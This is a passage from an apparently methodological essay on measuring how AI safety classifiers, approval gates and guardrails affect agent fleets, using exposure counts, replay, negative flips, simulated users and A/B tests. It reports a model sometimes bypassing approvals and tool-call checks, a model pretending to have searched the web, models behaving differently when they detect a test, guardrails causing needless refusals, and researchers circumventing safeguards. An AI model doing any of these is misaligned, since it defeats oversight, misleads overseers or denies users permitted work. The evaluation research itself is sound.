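| Denominator | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
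| All requests | 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.25% |
| All sessions | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| All users | 700 at most | 10,000 | 7% at most |
| Biologists' sessions | 4,800 | 5,000 | 96% |
| Other users' sessions | 200 | 95,000 | 0.2% |

An operator could truthfully report that the rule affects one request in 400, or one session in 20, even though it affects nearly everything the biologists do. The share of users who encounter the rule is the best quick check for this kind of concentration. If the same 5% of sessions had been spread at random across users, about 40% of users would have encountered the rule at least once during the week, instead of 7%.

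The rule can also affect more requests than the classifier flags, because after a switch, Anthropic keeps the conversation on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the flagged request comes halfway through a session on average, the weaker model answers about 2.5% of all requests in this example, ten times the share the classifier flagged.

At launch, Anthropic planned another safeguard for Fable 5 that would weaken the model's answers without notice when a request seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models. Claburn reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations were of average size, the rule would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. If they used the model ten times as much as the average customer, it would have affected at least 3%. Either way, the figure for total traffic greatly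 understates the effect on organisations that do this kind of work.

The safeguard originally left no trace, so customers could not have measured how often it affected them. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, two days after the launch, that Anthropic had agreed to make it visible after protests. When a classifier blocks an API request, Anthropic also returns the classifier's category, so an operator can count blocks by cause as well as by group.

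### How revisions moved the exposure

Exposure to the rule can change even when the agents do not. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch on the day after the launch but no longer did a day later. Larger revisions over the summer helped some users and hurt others.

The first increased false positives for programmers. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks in June because of US export controls, which the government imposed after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. The model came back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many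 more. In June, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

Many of these false blocks were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The false blocks therefore mostly affect legitimate work that resembles harmful work.

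The second revision, announced on August 7, cut biology-related fallbacks (Anthropic's word for switches to a weaker model) by about 85%. The benefit to a product's users depends on how many of that product's fallbacks biology had caused.

An operator can infer b, biology's share of all fallbacks before the update, from the fall in total fallbacks. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% and the others did not change, the total fell by a fraction 0.85 × b, so b is that fraction divided by 0.85. The table applies this to two made-up products.

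| Imaginary product | Fall in all fallbacks | Implied biology share before | Implied biology share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | 68% | 80% | 38% |
| Coding agent | 8.5% | 10% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that the 85% cut held on each product separately, although Anthropic gave it as a figure for all products together. It also assumes that the other classifiers and the mix of requests stayed the same. The contrast in the table is so large that it would remain even if the first assumption were far off. Biology's share of fallbacks on the chat application must have been at least 68%, because even eliminating all biology fallbacks could not have reduced the total by more than that share. For biology to have made up as large a share on the coding agent, the cut there would have had to be only about 11%.

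It is not entirely clear which requests Anthropic's 85% figure covers. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the cut was limited to those requests, dividing by 0.85 gives only their share of fallbacks, and biology's total share was higher. Fable 5 still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, except those from vetted users in special access schemes. The number of fallbacks a student encounters could therefore drop almost to zero, while the number for a drug designer hardly changes.

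The cybersecurity safeguards became more lenient with Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from them. In the same announcement, it also described the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop came from changing the rule itself to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

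Anthropic tested the same model with its normal safeguards, as Fable 5.1, and with lighter ones, as Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The commentator paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the 5.1-point difference to the effect of the cybersecurity safeguards on unrelated tasks. Anthropic agrees that the safeguards probably lowered the score, but the two runs could also differ partly by chance. If the safeguards caused the whole difference, they must have intervened in at least 5% of the tasks.

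Changing the model does not always reduce an agent's exposure to a safety rule. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, while Opus 5 does not. An operator who upgraded a biology agent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have increased the agent's exposure to such classifiers without changing any of the operator's own rules.

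### What a silent count misses

A silent run records how agents behave when the rule has no consequences. Once the rule is enforced, agents and users may adapt. An agent whose instructions mention an approval gate may avoid actions that need approval, even useful ones, and then fail at tasks in which the gate never stops anything. In the formula, s(g) is then no longer zero, and a group with low exposure can lose more than its exposure would otherwise allow. Other agents may try to get around the rule. In tests before the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model could still sometimes bypass approvals and the automated check on its tool calls. A biologist who expects a block may rephrase the question or take it to another company's model, and the next count will then show lower exposure although the rule is just as strict.

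Long tasks cause a different problem, because a single block can ruin hours of work. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of a block, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one block in n steps = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 5% for a task of 5 steps and 39% for one of 50. The true figure for long tasks is likely to be lower because real blocks cluster in certain tasks, but a count of blocked requests would still greatly understate the rule's effect on long-running agents. During the summer, some Fable 5 users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through (The Next Web, *'Access versus catastrophe'*, 2026). A block can also disrupt other agents. In the anonymous exam test, a block in Claude Code produced an error instead of an answer, and according to the write-up, one such error can halt a whole job shared among several agents.

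Benchmark results for Fable 5 fit this pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long agent tasks, fallbacks occurred on about 35% of tasks, and they happened mid-task. Task length may not be the only reason for the difference, since the classifiers mostly flagged science tasks on both benchmarks.

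The same benchmark shows why logs are weak evidence of a block's effect. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. This gap of about 5 points is between two different sets of tasks, and the science tasks may have been harder from the start. To measure the effect of the switch, the testers would have needed results for the same tasks with and without it.

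## Replaying the same tasks under the old and new rule

An operator can restore the starting point of most software tasks, and so can often get results for the same task with and without a rule. *Replay* means running the same recorded task or conversation again under a different rule. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question any number of times, whereas nobody can undo a medical treatment to collect a second independent result. For one mathematics test, Wang used about a thousand answers per question from each model.

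Replay doesn't entirely solve the problem that Holland described, because an agent may complete a task in one run and fail in the next under the same rule. The effect on a single task is therefore a difference between two probabilities. Write pᵢ(0) for the chance that the agent completes task *i* under the old rule and pᵢ(1) for its chance under the new one. The effect is

τᵢ = pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)

If a task succeeds 80% of the time under the old rule and 50% of the time under the new one, the rule change has an effect of −30 percentage points on that task. A single run under each rule could show a loss, a gain or no change.

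### From recorded tasks to an estimate

The operator first draws a random sample of real tasks from each group. It oversamples small groups and corrects for this when averaging over the fleet.

Every run has to start from the same state, with the files, databases and messages as they were when the task first arrived. Each run gets its own copy, so that nothing one run leaves behind affects the next. Tools that send emails or move money need harmless substitutes. It also helps to mix runs under the two rules in random order over the same hours, since a model provider could update its software during the test.

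With K runs under each rule, the difference for task *i* is

Dᵢ = (successes under the new rule − successes under the old rule) / K

The mean of these differences over N tasks estimates the average effect. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the N differences. Statisticians call this clustering by task. The formula counts tasks instead of runs because, as in the GAP benchmark, runs of the same task tend to turn out alike.

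Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, used this kind of design to test 15 guardrails, which are written instructions about when to avoid an action and what to do instead. They derived the guardrails from 461 records of coding agents misbehaving. They then ran Claude Code, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 other tasks, three times each with the guardrails and three times each without. Every run started in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with the same copy of a code repository. Each task combined legitimate work with one step meant to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

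| Share of runs with | No guardrails | Guardrails | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 | −51.7 to −33.0 |
| Troublesome step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 | +28.3 to +47.0 |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 | −17.0 to +3.0 |
| Needless refusal | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 | +12.7 to +26.7 |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 | +5.3 to +21.7 |

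The intervals are clustered by task. Treating the 600 runs as independent would have made the interval for abnormal behaviour about a quarter narrower. The fall in completed legitimate work is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 17 points, so an operator would need to test more tasks before treating the fall as zero.

Comparing results task by task shows more than the averages do. Abnormal behaviour appeared only without the guardrails in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, both with and without them in 33, and in neither case in 23. Three reviewers judged the guardrails' effect in each of the 300 guarded runs and found that safety improved in 129 and legitimate work suffered in 55. Dai and Wang class 29 of those 55 runs as beneficial because they also became safer, so their "adverse" category omits more than half of the runs in which legitimate work suffered.

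All of these results depend on reviewers who could see which runs had the guardrails. The reviewers agreed closely, but they could still have shared a bias. Because every task included a troublesome step, the results also don't show how often the guardrails would get in the way of ordinary work. Nobody checked how many of the run-by-run differences would have appeared between two unguarded runs of the same task.

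### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a task that succeeds under the old rule and fails under the new one. The negative flip rate is the fraction of all tasks that are negative flips.

The measure comes from research on updates to image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) gave the example of a photo program whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some photos that the old version labelled correctly. They also described two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Each copy labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but on 10.4% of the images one copy was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore give a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no change in accuracy.

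*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language model updates, where extra training reduced negative flips by up to 40%. It also adapts the idea to outputs such as summaries, which get a score instead of a pass or fail. *AgentDevel* (2026) applies the idea to agents, comparing the tasks a new version breaks with those it fixes before deciding whether to release that version.

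*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides negative flips by the number of tasks that the old version got right, rather than by the number of all tasks. In the invented fleet, 150 negative flips in security testing would be 30% of all security tests, or 37.5% of the 400 that succeeded under the old rule.

### Flips that happen anyway

Suppose every task succeeds 80% of the time and the rule has no effect. If the operator runs each task twice, the chance that the first run succeeds and the second fails is 0.8 × 0.2, so 16% of tasks appear to be negative flips. Another 16% go from failure to success. In general, the flip rate in each direction between two runs under the same rule is the mean of pᵢ(0) × [1 − pᵢ(0)] over the tasks. The overall success rate does not determine this rate. If 80% of tasks always succeeded and the rest always failed,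 there would be no flips.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each set-up was run ten times without changes, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. If the tasks vary independently, the share that go from success to failure between two runs is roughly the number of tasks times the variance of the score, or 500 × 0.015², which is about 11%. More than 50 tasks can therefore go from success to failure, with about as many going the other way, while the score moves by only a point or two.

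Setting the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model's reasoning about a change to a web framework was identical for 93 tokens. The model then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

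The remedy is to run the tasks twice under the old rule, count the outcomes that differ between those two runs, and subtract that count from the number that differ between the old and new rules. In the next example, 1,000 tasks each succeed 80% of the time under the old rule. The new rule makes 50 of them impossible and doesn't affect the other 950.

| First run, second run | Success to failure | Failure to success | Change in successes |
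|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, old rule | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Old rule, new rule | 192 | 152 | −40 |

The excess over the same-rule comparison is 32 tasks, but without the first row, an operator might conclude that the rule broke 192. The excess is smaller than the 50 blocked tasks because 10 of them fail in the first run anyway and another 8 would have flipped by chance. It can also understate harm when a rule makes other tasks more reliable, since this removes some of the chance flips. Calculating the excess separately for each group reduces this problem.

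More runs under the new rule help identify the blocked tasks. After one run, all 50 blocked tasks have failed, but so have about 190 of the 950 unaffected ones. After three runs, only about 8 unaffected tasks have failed every time, and after five, probably none. Rerunning the tasks that failed every time then helps rule out any that failed by chance.

Software that decides which changes to keep can adopt many that don't help if it ignores chance. *PACE* (2026) tested small models that kept any change to themselves that appeared to raise their score. They adopted between 13 and 21 changes per experiment on average, and 72% to 100% of these were not real improvements when checked without random sampling. When the models used a statistical test on matched results instead, they adopted fewer than one change per experiment on average.

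### More tasks or more repeats

Two kinds of variation contribute to the standard error. The rule affects some tasks more than others, and each task's result varies between runs. Wang separates them with a formula that, for K runs per rule on each of N tasks, gives

SE² = (V_task + V_repeat / K) / N

V_task is the variance of the true effects τᵢ between tasks. V_repeat is the variance of the difference between one run under each rule on the same task. Extra repeats reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both. In the example with 50 blocked tasks, V_task is 0.030 and V_repeat is 0.312, which gives these standard errors for different test sizes:

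| Tasks | Runs per rule on each task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.8 |

For a fixed number of runs, it is best to spread them over as many tasks as possible. But restoring the starting state and writing a reliable check can cost more than the runs themselves. If preparing a task costs as much as *c* pairs of runs, the cheapest design for a given precision uses about

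K = √(c × V_repeat / V_task)

In the example, that is 3 runs per rule if preparing a task takes as many resources as running one pair, and 10 if it takes as many as running ten pairs.

Running each task at least twice under each rule is worthwhile even when new tasks take no effort to add, because it lets the operator estimate V_task, the variance in the rule change's effect between tasks. V_task cannot be estimated from one outcome per task. To calculate it, the operator subtracts V_repeat / K, the part due to variation between repeats, from the variance of the observed differences Dᵢ. In the example, V_task corresponds to a standard deviation of 17 points around an average effect of −4, which strongly suggests that the loss is concentrated in some of the tasks.

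Eight runs per task may be too few to detect such differences. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compared an agent with an edited version of itself and found that, with eight runs per task, chance explained almost all of the spread between tasks. In a second test with 48 runs per task, the edited version completed 45.2% of its runs and the original 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2.

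Wang found that when comparing two models, results usually vary more between repeats than between tasks, so averaging over repeats helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems would have to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis didn't match their results by problem. Matching them lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.

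Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change on their 500 tasks takes about 9 runs of the whole set for each version, and a 1-point change about 36. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they apply only to a rule's effect on those tasks, not on others like them. Small groups of tasks need far more runs. Detecting a 2-point change in a group of 50 similar tasks would take about 90 runs of each task under each rule.

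### Runs that crash under one rule

Some runs end without a result because a connection fails, a time limit expires or the software stops with an error. Dropping these runs is safe only if the rule did not contribute to their ending early. Suppose an approval gate leaves 60 of 1,000 runs waiting until the software shuts them down, and agents completed 80% of both those tasks and the rest under the old rule. If the operator drops the 60 tasks, the success rate is 80% under both rules and the gate appears harmless. If the operator counts the 60 shutdowns as failures, the success rate under the new rule is 4.8 points lower.

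The operator should decide before the test which errors count as failures and which justify a retry. A provider's outage justifies a retry under either rule, but a timeout while waiting for approval does not. Comparing crash rates under the two rules also helps, since a higher rate under the new rule suggests that the rule is responsible, even if the error messages report a network problem.

When tasks are scored instead of marked pass or fail, a single average can mix outright failures with low scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports separately how often runs fail outright and how well the remaining runs score. Across three of its tasks combined, about 21% of runs failed outright. An operator can split the results of a rule change the same way. But if the rule makes runs on the hardest tasks crash, the average score of the runs that finish will rise even though no agent has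 improved.

### Freezing the history before the rule applies

Two runs of the same task often take different paths long before the rule matters, which adds noise to the comparison. An operator can avoid this by saving one run's history up to a chosen point and continuing from there under each rule.

Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, replayed the same tasks with teams of four agents. Three agents produced a recommendation, and the fourth chose one of three actions. Zhu ran the first three agents once and kept their work fixed, then gave the fourth agent the real recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or nothing. In 960 matched comparisons on simulated office tasks, the fourth agent broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the recommendation, 5.0% with the neutral message and 1.0% with nothing. But when the action was permitted, it completed only 56% of tasks without the recommendation,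 compared with 97% with it.

Zhu also used 192 frozen histories to test two safety instructions, comparing each with a fresh run of the original prompt:

| Instruction | Policy violations (points) | Success on permitted tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat recommendations as evidence without authority | −9.4 | −17.7 |
| Check the policy's requirements before acting | −8.9 | −8.9 |

The second instruction prevented almost as many violations at half the cost. Zhu also reran the original prompt unchanged, and the fourth agent's action differed between runs for 14 of the 192 histories (7.3%), even though it had only one choice to make.

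In a larger set of 959 histories, the fourth agent broke the policy in 218 cases with the real message. Hiding the message prevented 209 of these violations but led to violations in 31 cases that had gone well before, so the net reduction was 178. An operator should look at all the cases, because checking only the 218 original violations would give a success rate of 96% and miss the 31 new ones.

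Freezing the history isolates the rule's effect at one step, which may differ from its total effect. A real fleet-wide instruction would also reach the three agents that write the recommendation and might change what they recommend. Zhu's tasks allowed only one action, so they can't show whether an agent would recover after a block. To measure the total effect, an operator has to rerun the whole task.

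Freezing can save a lot of work when the rule is a classifier or gate that the agents have not been told about. The two rules have the same effect until the first stop, so the operator can start both continuations there. Tasks with no stop need no replay, so only 17% of tasks in the invented fleet would need one. This shortcut doesn't work for a line in the system prompt, which can influence the agent from its first word.

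### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published test of replay involved changing the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next response. Another model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. After the new model's release, they used the same grading model to measure how often it misbehaved in real use.

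In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the researchers improved the simulation and revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They also applied the method to earlier releases in hindsight. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 in 100,000.

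Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes seen over three model updates. A change counted as large if the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past, got 7 of the 13 right.

Replay did not beat the forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was slightly worse. Many rates barely moved between the models, and in those cases the simulation's errors exceeded the real change. Replay was better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. An operator should expect the same pattern for a rule that affects a few groups a lot and the rest hardly at all.

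Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so replay predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A realistic simulation would have matched the model's real behaviour. For the largest errors it didn't, so those errors came mainly from the replay environment and not from a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that their software generated responses differently from the live product, and they have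 since fixed it. Unrealistic tools are harder to fix, because a web page or database may have changed since the original conversation.

Researchers tested a solution on about 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside OpenAI. Another language model simulated the tools, so the agent under test could not damage live systems. A judge model was then used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

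Replay also makes it harder for a model to detect a test, which matters if models follow safety rules more carefully when there are signs that someone is watching. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of its real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, but it classified nearly all runs from conventional benchmarks that way.

Williams and colleagues changed the model, not a safety rule, so using their method for rule changes is an inference. It may work better for rule changes if an operator replays both rules in the same environment, because errors that affect both equally cancel out, whereas OpenAI compared a simulation with real use. But errors in the tools won't cancel if the rule changes how agents use them. The method also replays only one response, which suits a new line in a chat model's prompt better than a gate that can delay an agent for an hour. It can't measure behaviour rarer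 than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

The check with GPT-5.4's own conversations is useful for any operator. Before comparing two rules, the operator can replay the tasks under the old rule and see whether each group's success and block rates match the original logs. If a group's rates don't match, its environment is unrealistic and its estimated effect deserves little trust.

### Simulated users

A recorded conversation is no longer a reliable guide once the agent does something it didn't do in the recording. If the new rule makes the agent ask for confirmation, for example, the recording contains no reply to that question. Operators often have a language model play the user instead, but it may not respond as a person would.

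*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 simulated airline and shop requests. On a scale from 0 to 100 measuring resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, which made the agent's work easier. They gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes.

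The model that simulates the user also affects the agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated user, and the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This difference of about 9 points is larger than the effect of many rules, so both arms of a replay need the same simulated user.

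Even then, the errors differ between tasks and groups of people. On tasks that the agent never completed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks that it completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Some of the gap between 0% and 31% is probably due to chance, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to measure success. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%), and simulated users were a poorer guide to its results with the first group. A replay could therefore miss harm to the users the agent already serves worst.

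These errors cancel between two rules only if the rule change doesn't affect how much the outcome depends on the user. Approval gates and refusals do affect it. A simulated user who approves every request at once will make a gate seem to add almost no delay, but a real person may be away when the request arrives. After a refusal, a person may rephrase the request, argue or leave. The agent's success rate may not reveal a bad simulation. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scored simulated users on whether they followed their assigned role, and found that their most common failure barely showed in the agent's results.

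Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* measured how much using a model's predictions in place of human behaviour can distort an estimated effect. It used thousands of past experiments in which a website had shown readers different headlines. GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click on each headline, and its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the true effect. Corrections learned from the human results removed this shortfall. But such corrections work only if the model's predictions capture everything about the change that matters to people, and if predictions relate to behaviour as they did in past experiments. Nobody can verify either condition for a new kind of change, so an operator introducing a company's first approval gate would still need to observe real users.

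## Testing the rule on live traffic

An operator has to try a rule on real people to find out how they respond to it. In a live test, the operator randomly assigns some of the work to the new rule, keeps the rest under the old one and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, the two sets of work are alike on average in every other way, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect of the new rule. Internet companies call this an A/B test, and the largest companies run hundreds of them on millions of users every day, according to *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, a review of the methods by Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022).

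A live test usually measures a safety rule's drawbacks better than its benefits, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one task in 100,000 causes an accident under the old rule. If the invented fleet splits its 10,000 daily tasks evenly between the old and new rules, the half under the old rule will have one accident every 20 days on average. The operator therefore has to judge the benefit by more frequent warning signs, such as attempts at forbidden actions, or by offline tests.

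### What to randomise

The operator can assign the rule by request, session, user or organisation. Smaller units give more data points, so Khan Academy assigns versions of its AI tutor mostly by conversation when testing, and the same pupil may get one version today and another tomorrow (*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, 2026). The live tests of coding agents in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) also assigned versions by conversation, and a conversation kept its version if the user returned to it.

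Randomly assigning the rule by session works when a change affects only the session in which it happens, but the effects of a safety rule often last beyond that. A user whose request is blocked can open a new session and, in an evenly split test, has a 50% chance of getting the old rule. The job then gets done on the second attempt, which might not happen if every session used the new rule. Users also learn to phrase requests differently or stop asking. Assigning the rule by request is even worse for an agent, which might need approval for one step of a task but not for the next.

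Most online experiments assign versions by user, as Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) explain in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. Each user then has a consistent experience, and the company can measure outcomes that can only be measured per user, such as how often someone returns.

Even assigning the rule user by user can be too fine-grained when colleagues' agents work on the same files. An agent under the old rule can make a change that the new rule forbids another agent to make, so the test would underestimate both the work lost and the safety gained under the new rule. Assigning whole workspaces or organisations to one rule avoids this.

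Larger units make the estimate less precise, because tasks from the same unit tend to turn out alike. If each unit supplies *m* tasks and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same unit, a test on N tasks is about as precise as one on

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tasks. For example, 10,000 tasks from 500 users, with 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, are worth about 3,400 independent ones. If they come from 20 organisations with 500 tasks each, even a correlation of 0.02 reduces them to about 900.

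With so few organisations, chance can also prevent a comparison for a small group of agents. If only 3 of the 20 organisations do security testing and the operator splits the 20 evenly at random, there is about a one in five chance that all three get the same rule. The operator then couldn't use the test to estimate the rule's effect on security testing. Randomising separately within each kind of organisation prevents this.

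The analysis has to use the same unit as the assignment. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) warn in *Online Experiments* that if a test assigns users to groups but the analysis treats page views as independent, too many results will look significant. One remedy is to resample users many times, keeping each user's data together, and see how much the estimate varies.

Counting the units in each group before looking at any outcome can also reveal problems with the test. If 100,000 users were supposed to split evenly but the data contain 50,600 under the old rule and 49,400 under the new one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new rule may, for example, be crashing some sessions before the software records them. Kohavi and Longbotham advise hiding a test's results when a mismatch this unlikely appears. They also recommend regular A/A tests, which give both groups the same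 version and should show a significant difference only about 5% of the time.

When a rule rarely applies, most tasks add only noise to the comparison. The operator can run the rule silently on the comparison group and analyse only the tasks that the rule stops or would have stopped, which Larsen and colleagues call triggered analysis. In the invented fleet, the gate lowers completion by 0.5 points overall but by 2.9 points on the 17% of tasks that it stops. By their rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting the overall effect requires about 100,000 independent tasks under each rule. Triggered analysis requires about 17,000, of which the gate would stop about 3,000. As in the exposure forecast, multiplying the effect on stopped tasks by the exposure gives the effect on the whole fleet, provided that the gate doesn't affect tasks it never stops.

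### When agents affect one another

An A/B test assumes that the rule assigned to one unit does not change the results of another. Agents that share tools, queues or messages can easily break this assumption, which can make the estimated effect too high or too low.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing method on some passengers. If those passengers book more rides as a result, fewer drivers remain for everyone else, and the new method looks better than it is. Agents that share a limited computing budget could have the opposite problem. If the new rule makes some of them give up early, the agents under the old rule get more computing time and do better than usual, so the test exaggerates how much the new rule hurts performance.

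In other cases, the change affects the comparison group along with the test group, and the measured difference between them shrinks. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that if a new version crashes a shared server, users of both versions lose their work. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a recommendation system that learns from all its users can also spread some of a change's effect to users who never received the change. The same could happen with agents that share a memory of past work.

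Agents affect each other more directly through messages. In Zhu's teams of four, the last agent broke the policy far more often when it received the others' recommendation. A new rule for those three agents could therefore change the fourth's behaviour even if the fourth was still under the old rule, so the whole team has to be under the same rule.

Queues are common because agents often pass difficult cases to people. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes randomized tests of an AI customer service agent in which the same human operators took over difficult cases from both groups of customers. If the agent handed over fewer cases, waiting times would fall for both groups, so the difference between the groups would not include that part of the benefit.

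A small test can also miss a delay that appears only when everyone uses the queue. Suppose the approval gate in the invented fleet sends 1,700 requests a day to one reviewer, who takes 45 seconds over each on average. If requests arrive at random around the clock and the time each one takes also varies at random, a standard formula for queues gives these delays:

| Share of tasks under the gate | Requests an hour | Average time to approval |
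|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 49 seconds |
| 50% | 35 | 81 seconds |
| 100% | 71 | 6.5 minutes |

A test on 10% or even 50% of tasks would show few timeouts, but if every task needed approval, many agents might time out while waiting for it.

One way to find out is to run a switchback test, in which the whole fleet alternates between the two rules, perhaps every half day. The queue then has its full load whenever the new rule applies. Requests left over from one period can affect the next, so the operator discards the data from just after each switch. Another way is to give each group its own reviewers or computing budget, in proportion to its size. But a switchback test with two periods a day gives only 28 periods to compare in two weeks, and reviewers assigned to one group can't help when another group's reviewers are busy.

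Splitting traffic unequally can also create a difference that the rule didn't cause. In one Microsoft experiment, a small change to how a web page generated its results seemed to slow the site down. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker found that both versions stored finished pages in the same limited memory, and the old version had filled most of it because it received far more traffic. They fixed the comparison by adding a second control group the same size as the test group. A new line in a system prompt could cause the same problem, since model providers store the processed form of recent prompts.

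### Raising the share in stages

Operators usually begin by testing a rule on less than half the traffic. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend starting with a small share, to catch serious errors, and then moving to an even split, which gives the most precise comparison. They also advise running a test for at least a week, because people behave differently at weekends, and longer if users need time to get used to the change.

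Changing the traffic split during a test can make the better version look worse. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) described this problem in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*. The table uses figures from their example, as quoted by Conversion, a company that advises on such tests. In the example, a website has a million visitors a day, and the outcome is the share who buy something or take some other desired step.

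| Day | Visitors, new version | Success, new version | Visitors, old version | Success, old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 10,000 | 2.30% | 990,000 | 2.02% |
| Saturday | 500,000 | 1.20% | 500,000 | 1.00% |
| Both days pooled | 510,000 | 1.2% | 1,490,000 | 1.7% |

The new version did better on both days but looks clearly worse in the pooled data. Both versions did worse on Saturday, which accounted for 98% of the new version's visitors but only 34% of the old version's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

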